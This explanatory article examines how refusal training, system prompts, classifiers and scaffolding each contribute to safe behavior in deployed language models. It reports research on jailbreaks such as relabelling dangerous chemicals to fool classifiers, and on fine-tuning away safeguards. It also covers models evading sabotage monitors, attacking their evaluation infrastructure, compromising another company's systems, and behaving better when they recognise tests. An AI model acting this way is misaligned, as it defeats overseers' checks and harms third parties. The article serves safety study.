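# Where the safe behavior of a deployed language model system comes from

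## The layers of a deployed language model system

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies usually offer the model as part of a larger system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic does with Claude. The system also includes hidden instructions, screening programs and ordinary software for showing answers and running commands. When such a product declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a screening program that blocked the question before it reached the model, and users often can't tell which from the wording.

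A layer is a part of the system that affects its behavior and that someone can change separately. Pretraining data is the large collection of text from which the model first learns. Fine-tuning is the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Both shape the weights, the numbers inside the model, which stay fixed once training ends. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator (the company running the product) places before the conversation. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that score inputs, outputs or the main model's internal activity, and can trigger a block. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around the models, such as tools, permissions, age checks and logs.

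Large developers now spread their safeguards over several layers. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes growing agreement among them that model training alone cannot secure a product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and detection of abuse after the fact.

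### The path of a risky request

A user might ask a chat product to find a weakness in a named company's web server, write a program that exploits it, and run the program.

Before the model starts answering, an input classifier scores the text for signs of misuse. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the request or hands it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. The model's developer usually runs this classifier and can retrain it or move the threshold without changing the main model, so changes can come within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a safeguard against its use for developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage in which Anthropic described limiting the model's effectiveness on such requests without notifying the user. By June 11, Anthropic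 had changed the safeguard to trigger fallback instead, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026).

Users learn different things about a block depending on how they access the system. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 goes to another Claude model, and the user sees a notice naming that model. On the API, the programming interface for developers, the system by default just blocks the request and returns a machine-readable reason.

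If the request passes, software places the system prompt before the user's words, and the model receives both as one text. The prompt might include an instruction to help attack a server only when the user has permission to test it. In a consumer app, the model's developer writes these instructions; a company building on the API writes its own, or none. They can be edited without retraining the model. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic's reviewers saw that the underlying model gave specific guidance on using illegal drugs when a user framed the question as harm reduction. The company rewrote the default system prompt so the model would decline to give doses, timing and drug combinations but still offer information that could save a life. Anthropic reported a significant improvement in its app and left the corresponding change in training to future releases.

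A bad edit to the system prompt also takes effect quickly. Heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that an unauthorized change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused it to spread false claims about South Africa for several hours in May 2025. Users could see the strange answers but not the instructions behind them, and xAI later promised to publish its prompt.

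Next, the model turns the combined text into an answer. For the hacking request, this could be a refusal, general advice on server security or a working exploit, depending largely on the model's weights. If the developer keeps the weights private, only it can change them, and doing so means more training, new tests and usually a new release. Outsiders see the model's answers. The developer can also measure the model's internal activity, but the model contains no readable list of rules.

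An output classifier then checks the answer. It has the same owner as the input classifier and changes at the same speed. In early designs the two worked separately, and attackers exploited this by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that didn't have the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a single classifier that scores question and answer together, which cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic added a probe, a very small classifier that works on the main model's internal activity. The probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier, which reduced the added computing to about 1%. In a system of this kind, part of the checking happens while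 the model is producing its answer, so the layers no longer run strictly in the order of input check, model and output check.

The last layer is the scaffolding, the software that displays the answer or, if the model has produced a command, determines whether the command runs and what it can reach. A server exploit has no effect inside a sandbox, a sealed environment with no route to the outside network. The company that builds the product controls the scaffolding and can change it with an ordinary update. Users see some of it, such as a request for permission, but little else. The same warning can also have different consequences depending on the scaffolding. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized behavior pauses a task by GPT-6 Astra, a user of ChatGPT or of the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue. OpenAI explains that on the API, the task just stops.

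Often no one can see the whole path. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that one company may supply the model, another may host it, and a third may add instructions and filters, and that each typically sees only the parts it manages.

### What training leaves in the weights

During pretraining, the developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. By repeating this an enormous number of times, the software trains the model in grammar, facts and skills. If the text describes how software attacks work, the model learns something about that too. For Fable 5, Anthropic used public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and filtered the data.

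A pretrained model continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing them. Fine-tuning adds those habits by further adjusting the same weights. Developers train the model on example answers, then use reinforcement learning to make answers that a grader scores highly more likely. At this stage, Anthropic aims for an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. OpenAI includes adversarial prompts in its training so that the model keeps refusing when pressed.

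A developer can delete a system prompt or disconnect a classifier without changing the underlying model. Safety training, however, adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for everything else, so there is usually no separate component for refusals that the developer could remove. To see how a model behaves without its safety training, the developer needs an earlier saved copy or a specially trained variant, such as a helpful-only model, which will assist with harmful requests.

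The difference in score between a model and its helpful-only version is only a rough measure of what safety training contributes. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests for the model behind Fable 5 on an earlier helpful-only version, which still showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use tasks. Anthropic thought the effect too small to change its conclusions, though it had not directly compared that version's performance with the final model's.

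Some trained behavior also depends on a signal from outside the weights. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter refusal boundary for cybersecurity and applies it to accounts that it assesses as higher risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar protections for teenagers. Fine-tuning taught the model age-appropriate limits, which apply when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. If the age check mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, these limits may not apply, even if the model learned them well.

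### Three ways of not doing harm

If the hacking request produces no exploit, the model may be unable to write one, it may have been trained to decline, or something outside the model may have blocked the result.

Anthropic tested a case that illustrates inability by giving models a set of crashes in the Firefox browser and having them try to build a working exploit from one. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, while the newer Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4%. Opus 4.8 frequently gained control of a processor register but rarely got further. A model disposed to refuse would probably have stopped sooner, so Opus 4.8's failures look like a lack of skill.

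Trained refusal lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on laboratory knowledge that a biological attack would require. The model scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90.00%, a difference of 16 questions. The higher score is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of those 16 wrong had it tried, but the lower score is not a reliable measure of the model's knowledge because it counts refusals as failures.

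Fable 5's biology safeguards block requests from outside the model. At launch, classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Someone asking for help with a lab result in August could therefore get an answer from Fable to a question that would have gone to Opus in June.

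The three differ most when somebody moves or alters part of the system.

| Why no harm results | Someone copies the weights | Someone replaces the system prompt | The product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unable | The gap goes with them | The gap mostly remains | Search or better tools may fill it |
| The model declines | The refusal goes with them, until someone fine-tunes it away | The refusal usually holds, sometimes less firmly | The refusal mostly holds, unless it depends on a signal from the product |
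| An outside layer blocks | The block stays behind | A separate classifier still works | The block may tighten, loosen or disappear |

Someone who steals the weights can therefore avoid every block that runs outside the model. Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. With open-weight models, no theft is needed. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama 4 models and offers separate guard models to run beside them, but whoever downloads the weights decides whether to use the guards. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) warns that deployed behavior may differ from Meta's own figures, depending on system prompts, safety layers and further fine-tuning.

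Inability is also less dependable than it may appear from the table. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound because other prompts, longer runs, more fine-tuning or different scaffolding could bring out behavior that its tests missed.

A user may not be able to tell whether the model refused a request, a classifier blocked it, or the model lacked the ability to fulfill it, so testers have to design their tests with this in mind. When Anthropic hired outsiders to attack Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it chose tasks that two older Claude models could usually complete. This largely ruled out inability as the reason an attack failed, but it still left unclear whether the weights or a classifier had stopped the attack.

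### Aligned models and safe systems

"The model is aligned" and "the system behaves safely" are different claims. Alignment, in the narrow sense, means that the model itself tends to act as its developers and users intend, even when nothing outside it would stop it from doing otherwise. Safety, in the wider sense, depends on what happens when people use the whole product.

Anthropic used the narrow sense of alignment when it launched Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. It assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the two have the same weights. This inference is valid only if alignment is a property of the weights.

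It is useful to have a separate word for the dispositions in a model's weights because they go wherever the weights go, including into the developer's own laboratory, where a model may be at work before its public safeguards exist. Outside layers can also hide a bad disposition. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the problem. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A test that measured only whether an attack got through a working set of safeguards might have shown no difference between the two models. Developers also cannot count on monitors to catch everything. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors on sabotage tasks when testers told it to try. The company says that monitoring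 cannot replace good alignment and that it wants future models never to trigger these safeguards.

The product teams' view matches an older engineering tradition. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, holds that neither software nor a trained model can be unsafe by itself. Harm comes when the software acts on the world, as when a controller accelerates a car or a physician follows a program's suggestion for radiation treatment. On this view, analyzing the model alone cannot establish safety.

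Neumann and Singh give an example that is hard to explain by looking only at the language model. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service labels the case a crisis, and a language model writes a response based on that label. The employer then receives a formal report about what was only a remark about a stressful moment. This can happen even if the language model is not misaligned, and testing the model in isolation would probably reveal nothing wrong. A test of the whole chatbot might catch the bad outcome without showing which component, or which combination, produced it.

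One commenter on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* went further, arguing that only applications of a model can be unsafe, leaving aside "exotic concerns" about models that develop aims of their own. The same commenter accepted that tests of GPT-4 had shown it was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that was not already dangerous. That is a large concession, because it treats a model's inability to do something dangerous as a safety property of the model. The concerns the commenter set aside have also become less exotic. In 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI now treats unauthorized action by a model, without a malicious user, as one of its two main routes to severe cyber harm.

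*AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that the choice has to be made case by case. This position is more defensible than the one it answers, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that safety is not a model property. The Hugging Face incident fits the case-by-case view. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the same weights could have behaved acceptably in the public product while causing harm in an evaluation that lacked those safeguards.

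The two measures can also diverge between releases. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, and that safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved its responses. Buyers could therefore judge the same weights differently depending on whether they test the app or the bare model through the API. The app's results may also change over time, since Anthropic describes its scores for Fable 5, with classifiers and system prompt in place, as a snapshot from early June 2026.

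## How a layer's contribution is measured

A layer's contribution is the change in a measured rate when a tester removes that layer and holds everything else fixed. Researchers call this removal an ablation. The rate might be the share of harmful requests the system answers, or the share of harmless ones it refuses. If a system answers 10% of harmful requests with its classifier off and 8% with it on, the classifier lowers the rate by 2 percentage points for that system and those requests.

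The same classifier might contribute far more in another system, because its contribution depends on which other layers are present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The dependence on other layers is one reason that worth is hard to determine.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. A tester sends the same harmful requests to four configurations of one system.

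| Protection in place (invented example) | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Refusal training alone | 10% |
| Classifier alone | 20% |
| Both | 8% |

If the developer adds the classifier first, the rate falls from 100% to 20%, so the classifier contributes 80 points. If refusal training is already in place, the classifier lowers the rate from 10% to 8% and contributes 2 points. Refusal training contributes 90 points if it is added first and 12 if it is added second.

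Part of this gap arises because refusal training has already brought the rate down to 10%, so no further layer can lower it by more than 10 points. If the two layers' errors were independent, the classifier would miss 20% of the remaining harmful requests and lower the rate by 8 points, to 2%. It lowers the rate by only 2 points because the errors are correlated. The classifier misses 20% of harmful requests overall, but 80% of those that get past refusal training.

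One way to get a single number for each layer is to average its contribution over the possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the members of a group. The classifier gets (80 + 2) / 2 = 41 points and refusal training gets (90 + 12) / 2 = 51. The method's main advantage is that the contributions add up to the full drop, here 92 points, from 100% to 8%. However, it requires many tests, because it needs a rate for every combination of layers present or absent, and five layers have 32 combinations.

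The averages also hide what most people want to know, so the four rates in the table are more useful. A company thinking of switching off the classifier needs the 2-point figure, since its model will keep its refusal training. An attacker who has fine-tuned the refusals away but still has to get past the classifier gains 12 points. No change that either of them can make has an effect of 41 points. Very different systems can also share the same averages. If training alone left 15% and the classifier alone 25%, with both together still at 8%, the Shapley values would again be 51 and 41, but removing the classifier would raise the rate by 7 points. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026), which used Shapley values to choose attacks that help developers build safer models, found that high individual values don't guarantee a good combination either.

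### How much real layers overlap

For two layers that check the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of attacks that get past both as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates of the two layers and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *ρ* at zero, only the product remains, and this is the figure that people have in mind when they multiply failure rates. In the invented example, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*, so a joint rate of 8% means a correlation of 0.5.

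Engineers have known for decades that it is risky to assume failures are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

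Language models that check the same actions can also miss the same ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an AI agent's next action may run. One was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and four were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

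Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. Counting referral to a human as a miss, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.9 and 2.1. The invented pair above would be equivalent to about 1.3.

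A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to a stack. The rules and the average judge had nearly the same miss rate on the stricter count, 13.9% and 13.3%. But when Yang added each to stacks of three judges, the rules caught 86 harmful actions that the judges had let through across the four possible stacks, while a fourth judge caught 22. An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but added nothing to the stacks, because the judges were already catching those actions.

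A list of rules isn't always a good second layer. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from an area they didn't cover. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the rules, and someone who knew them could write an action that matches none. Yang also found no correlation between the rules and judges in the data, but couldn't establish that they fail independently.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers that adapted to the defenses. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open-weight model with weak refusal training, and tried to get it to help with 100 harmful requests. They left out the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model, and first attacked the other six one at a time. All six failed separately on 47% of attempts. When they attacked the six together, 57% of attempts got through. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about 7 points.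 None of the four pairs they assembled did better than its stronger member.

The number of harmless prompts the full system refused also couldn't be predicted from the safeguards' separate results. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Around Llama 2, a model that already refuses readily, the full stack blocked all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless prompt, which a tester who counted only the attacks would have missed.

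A layer's contribution also depends on the attack. The guard model cut the success rate of one automated attack on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, a contribution of 71 points. It cut the success rate of a second kind of attack, which had about a thirtieth of the search budget, from 22% to 19%.

### Who can run which comparison

To measure a contribution, the tester needs a version of the system without the layer, and often only the developer has one.

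| Comparison | Developer | Invited tester | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining rerun on different data | Yes, at great expense | Rarely | On smaller models of their own |
| Base or helpful-only model against the finished one | Yes | If the developer supplies it | Base models only, where the weights are public |
| API with and without a system prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have the prompt's text |
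| Classifiers on and off | Yes | If the developer allows it | Only with open-weight models |

Changing the pretraining data means training a new model from scratch, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did with filtered text. For refusal training, a helpful-only model is usually a better comparison than a base model, which has only been pretrained. A base model may fail to give harmful help simply because it doesn't follow instructions well.

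Anthropic invites external evaluators to test versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The European Union's AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give qualified external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Companies are exempt if they have shown the model to be as safe as an existing one, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

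Anyone with API access can send the same requests with and without a system prompt, and Anthropic has published results of this kind for Claude Fable 5. Comparing a chat app with the API isolates the prompt's effect less well, because the two may also differ in their classifiers, tools and fallback. Outsiders can also add layers. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small experiment that varied system prompts and content filters around a model with fixed weights. Combining a system prompt with filtering served harmless requests better than filtering alone. This kind of test measures the added layers well, but its baseline still includes whatever the model's provider runs behind the API.

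When several companies share a system, each can switch off only its own layers, so perhaps nobody can fill in all four rows of the worked example. Neumann and Singh add that most audits of single components leave the other components unchanged, so they can miss effects that arise only in certain combinations. An ablation has the same weakness unless the tester repeats it with different surrounding layers.

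### What can distort the result

Two layers can have correlated errors without sharing a flaw, because some requests are harder to stop than others and any two layers will tend to fail on those. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of the request accounted for 71% of the correlation among Vicuna's weaker safeguards. Yang's estimates for the judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted misses. A test set with more hard requests can therefore make a second layer look less useful, even if neither layer has changed.

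Developers may also use one layer to train another. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on feedback from a guard model, the same kind of classifier that would later screen their answers. The larger models became less harmful, while a small one drifted toward refusing almost everything. If a tester then disconnects the guard, part of its influence remains in the fine-tuned model's weights. The tester will attribute that part to fine-tuning, although fine-tuning without the guard would have produced a different model.

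A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it does in ordinary use. Anthropic reported significant rates of this recognition in Claude Mythos 5, and it didn't always appear in the model's written reasoning. If recognizing a test makes a model refuse more often, the tester will overestimate the effect of training and underestimate the effect of the classifiers around the model. Removing a layer could also change how artificial a conversation looks, for example when a model that normally runs with a long system prompt has none.

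Small samples are a more ordinary problem. With 100 requests in each condition, the difference between 10% and 8% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 1,600 requests per condition. Sending the same requests through both configurations helps a lot. If the classifier only ever turns answers into blocks, six such changes are enough for a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, and about 300 requests should produce them. The grading also has to be reliable. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their automated grader identical material twice, its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of cases, more than twice the 2-point effect in the invented example.

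The definition of success can matter just as much. One of Yang's judges often referred actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The right choice depends on whether the product has a human to review referrals.

Finally, the system may change during the test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of them, only a log field recording which model had replied showed the substitution. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so any difference between the collections could partly have been a difference between the two models. A tester who runs the full system one week and the reduced system the next has the same problem if the developer updates a classifier in between.

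### Aligned models behind bounded filters

Even a tester who avoids all these problems learns only what the layers do at their current strength. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) concluded in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that as the filter around a model gets more and more computing power, the harm that remains after alignment training levels off above zero, at what they call a harm floor.

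Their argument starts from the idea that alignment training makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible. They call such training support-preserving, since every answer the model could give before remains possible afterwards. A bounded filter may query the model only a limited number of times for each request. They argue that if harmful answers remain possible and the filter can't examine everything, some harm will always get through.

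For the experiment, they took prompts about cybersecurity and from a public collection of unsafe requests, and ran several models behind filters with budgets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 queries. The simplest filter, which they call black-box, samples several answers and picks the one with the lowest risk score, based on keywords. A second also takes account of an answer's length and signs of confidence, and a third uses repeated queries to set a threshold for acceptable risk. They also tried a layered filter with more elaborate checks. A keyword-based rule then labeled the chosen answer as harmful or safe. The black-box filter gave these rates of harmful answers:

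| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

No combination of model and filter reached zero, but the rates were still falling at the largest budget in all nine combinations for which the paper lists figures. For the largest model, going from 1 query to 16 halved the rate, a cut of about 29% for each fourfold increase in budget. The next fourfold increase cut it by another 25%. A rate that kept falling like this would slowly approach zero, with no floor. The decline clearly slows for the smallest model, but three points aren't enough to tell a floor from a long decline.

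The measurements are also noisy or uneven in a way the paper doesn't explain. A filter that works by choosing among answers has nothing to choose from when the budget is one query, so the first two filters should give the same result there. They differ by 2 or 3 points for every model, about as much as the whole drop from 16 queries to 64. Dutt and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, so it's hard to judge how much of the difference is chance.

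The keyword labels are a more serious weakness. If the rule wrongly flags some harmless answers, such as a security lesson that uses attack vocabulary, the measured rate could stay above zero even when no harmful answer gets through. The filters also choose answers by keywords, so they may be learning to satisfy the labels. Without human judgments, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 9% is actually harmful.

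The theory's central proposition is that every bounded filter must leave at least some fixed amount of harm. But a filter that always replies "I can't help with that" is bounded and leaves none. It would be useless, but the proposition doesn't require the filter to be useful, and the experiment doesn't measure usefulness. One supporting theorem gives a minimum for the remaining harm that shrinks as the number of queries grows, which is compatible with harm approaching zero. Another accounts for usefulness by comparing the filter with an ideal one that keeps all the harmless answers. However, it applies to specially constructed models whose harmful answers are hidden by cryptography, and it's unclear whether ordinary models resemble them.

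In a smaller study, Dutt and colleagues tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, first without added protection, then with a safety prompt, and then with both the prompt and a keyword filter. This comes closer to measuring each layer's contribution, but they added the layers in only one order and published no rates for the separate steps. They report that every model still gave some harmful answers.

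The data support the narrower conclusion that simple filters with up to 64 queries left a substantial rate of flagged answers on these prompts. Dutt and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they caution that their floors are not definitive lower bounds for every system. To show that a floor exists, they would need much larger budgets, human labels, and a count of how many harmless requests each filter still answers.

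## Pretraining data: models trained from scratch on filtered or added text

To measure what pretraining data contributes, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different text, which takes a lot of computing. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. These models had 6.9 billion parameters, or individual weights, while some commercial models have trillions.

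These experiments have mainly tested whether removing text that contains dangerous knowledge keeps a model from learning it, and whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model tends to act.

### Keeping dangerous biology out

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a two-stage filter so that screening hundreds of millions of documents would take little compute. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky topics, then searched all the training text for those terms with a simple program. More than 90% of documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A classifier scored the rest, and the filter removed those that scored above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% of the compute used for training.

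A stricter version used no classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training text. The weaker version filtered the main text the same way and used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that all the models trained on the same amount.

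The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as the genetic modification of viruses, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. On the standard set of questions, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, the team had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the standard set, so there was fairly little knowledge for the filter to prevent.

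Filtering also withstood fine-tuning better than other safeguards did. Someone with a model's weights can usually undo its safety training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

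Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering by fine-tuning would cost less than $100 in computing. Pretraining a model of this size costs about $80,000 at their price of $4 an hour for an H100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, which may be the harder part for many people.

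Maiwald and colleagues also experimented on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on what they had removed. This restored nearly all the lost ability and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. Developers of open biology models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, for example, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

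### When the missing text is in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions written to be hard for a non-expert alone but easy with the abstract of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract. The filter had removed facts about biological threats, but the models had still learned from the remaining text how to read and draw conclusions.

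A product with web search could therefore restore much of what the filter removed, even with the weights unchanged. Circuit breaking did better here because it also impaired the models' use of the supplied text. But none of the safeguards held when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

*Deep Ignorance* offers two reasons why this weakness may matter less than it seems. A person who can search for a dangerous paper can also read it, so the model may add little. And a company that keeps its weights private could connect a filtered model to a database that only trusted users can access. The scaffolding then controls who gets the knowledge, and the filter keeps other users from getting it from the model itself.

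According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), most leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, filter pretraining data for safety to some extent. Outsiders can't judge how well this works. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, developers had mentioned such filters without explaining exactly what they removed or how they checked the result.

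More recent research tries to use the dangerous text. In July 2026, Anthropic described a method that confines sensitive knowledge to modules inside the model that a developer can switch on or off. This would make the knowledge almost as easy to remove as a classifier. *DETER* (2026) repeatedly trains a model against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining to test whether this makes the knowledge harder to add later.

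### Adding text about AI systems

Pretraining data contains many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model that reads them becomes more likely to behave that way. Their baseline was a model trained on unfiltered text, based on the one from *Deep Ignorance*. For a second model, they used a list of terms to find and remove text about AI. The list flagged about 9% of documents. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

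They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Some of the scenarios closely matched the synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks for which the team had written no documents, to test whether the effect carried over. Before any fine-tuning, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

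| Training text | Scenarios matched by synthetic documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. Bad examples made a small difference, and only where the documents matched the scenarios.

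All four models then went through identical fine-tuning. With a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points before fine-tuning to 25 after, so roughly 70% of it remained. The system prompt also lowered the rates, so the change can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

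The model pretrained with added text about bad AI behavior was less misaligned after fine-tuning than the model pretrained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in later training. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply imitate the AI systems described in their training data. The evidence that examples of good AI behavior help is much stronger than the evidence that examples of bad behavior do lasting damage.

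The fine-tuning was also poorly matched to the test, because its safety examples mostly concerned harmful or toxic requests, while the scenarios were about deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. Fine-tuning aimed at those problems might have closed much of the gap, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two layers is the better place for a developer to work on them. The scenarios also only require choosing the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task with tools.

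Adding the good examples late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, a model that got them only in the last 1% of its training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that had them from the start. The late version also used about a tenth as much synthetic text, so the two models differed in both timing and quantity. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests timing alone by introducing the same data at different stages and then fine-tuning each model the same way. Adding the good examples slightly reduced general ability, with average benchmark scores 2 to 4 points lower than the unfiltered model's.

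### How easily later training overrides the added text

Because late additions work, most follow-up studies have used midtraining, which continues pretraining on selected documents before fine-tuning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried it on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They midtrained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods pick the same crew.

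When the charter and cost later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheaper crew over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, the two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally, so asking them only about their values would have shown almost no difference.

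Midtraining helped models follow rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated, but not reliably. When all the fine-tuning examples favored the charter, the largest model followed these rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents. A 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 26% to 37%.

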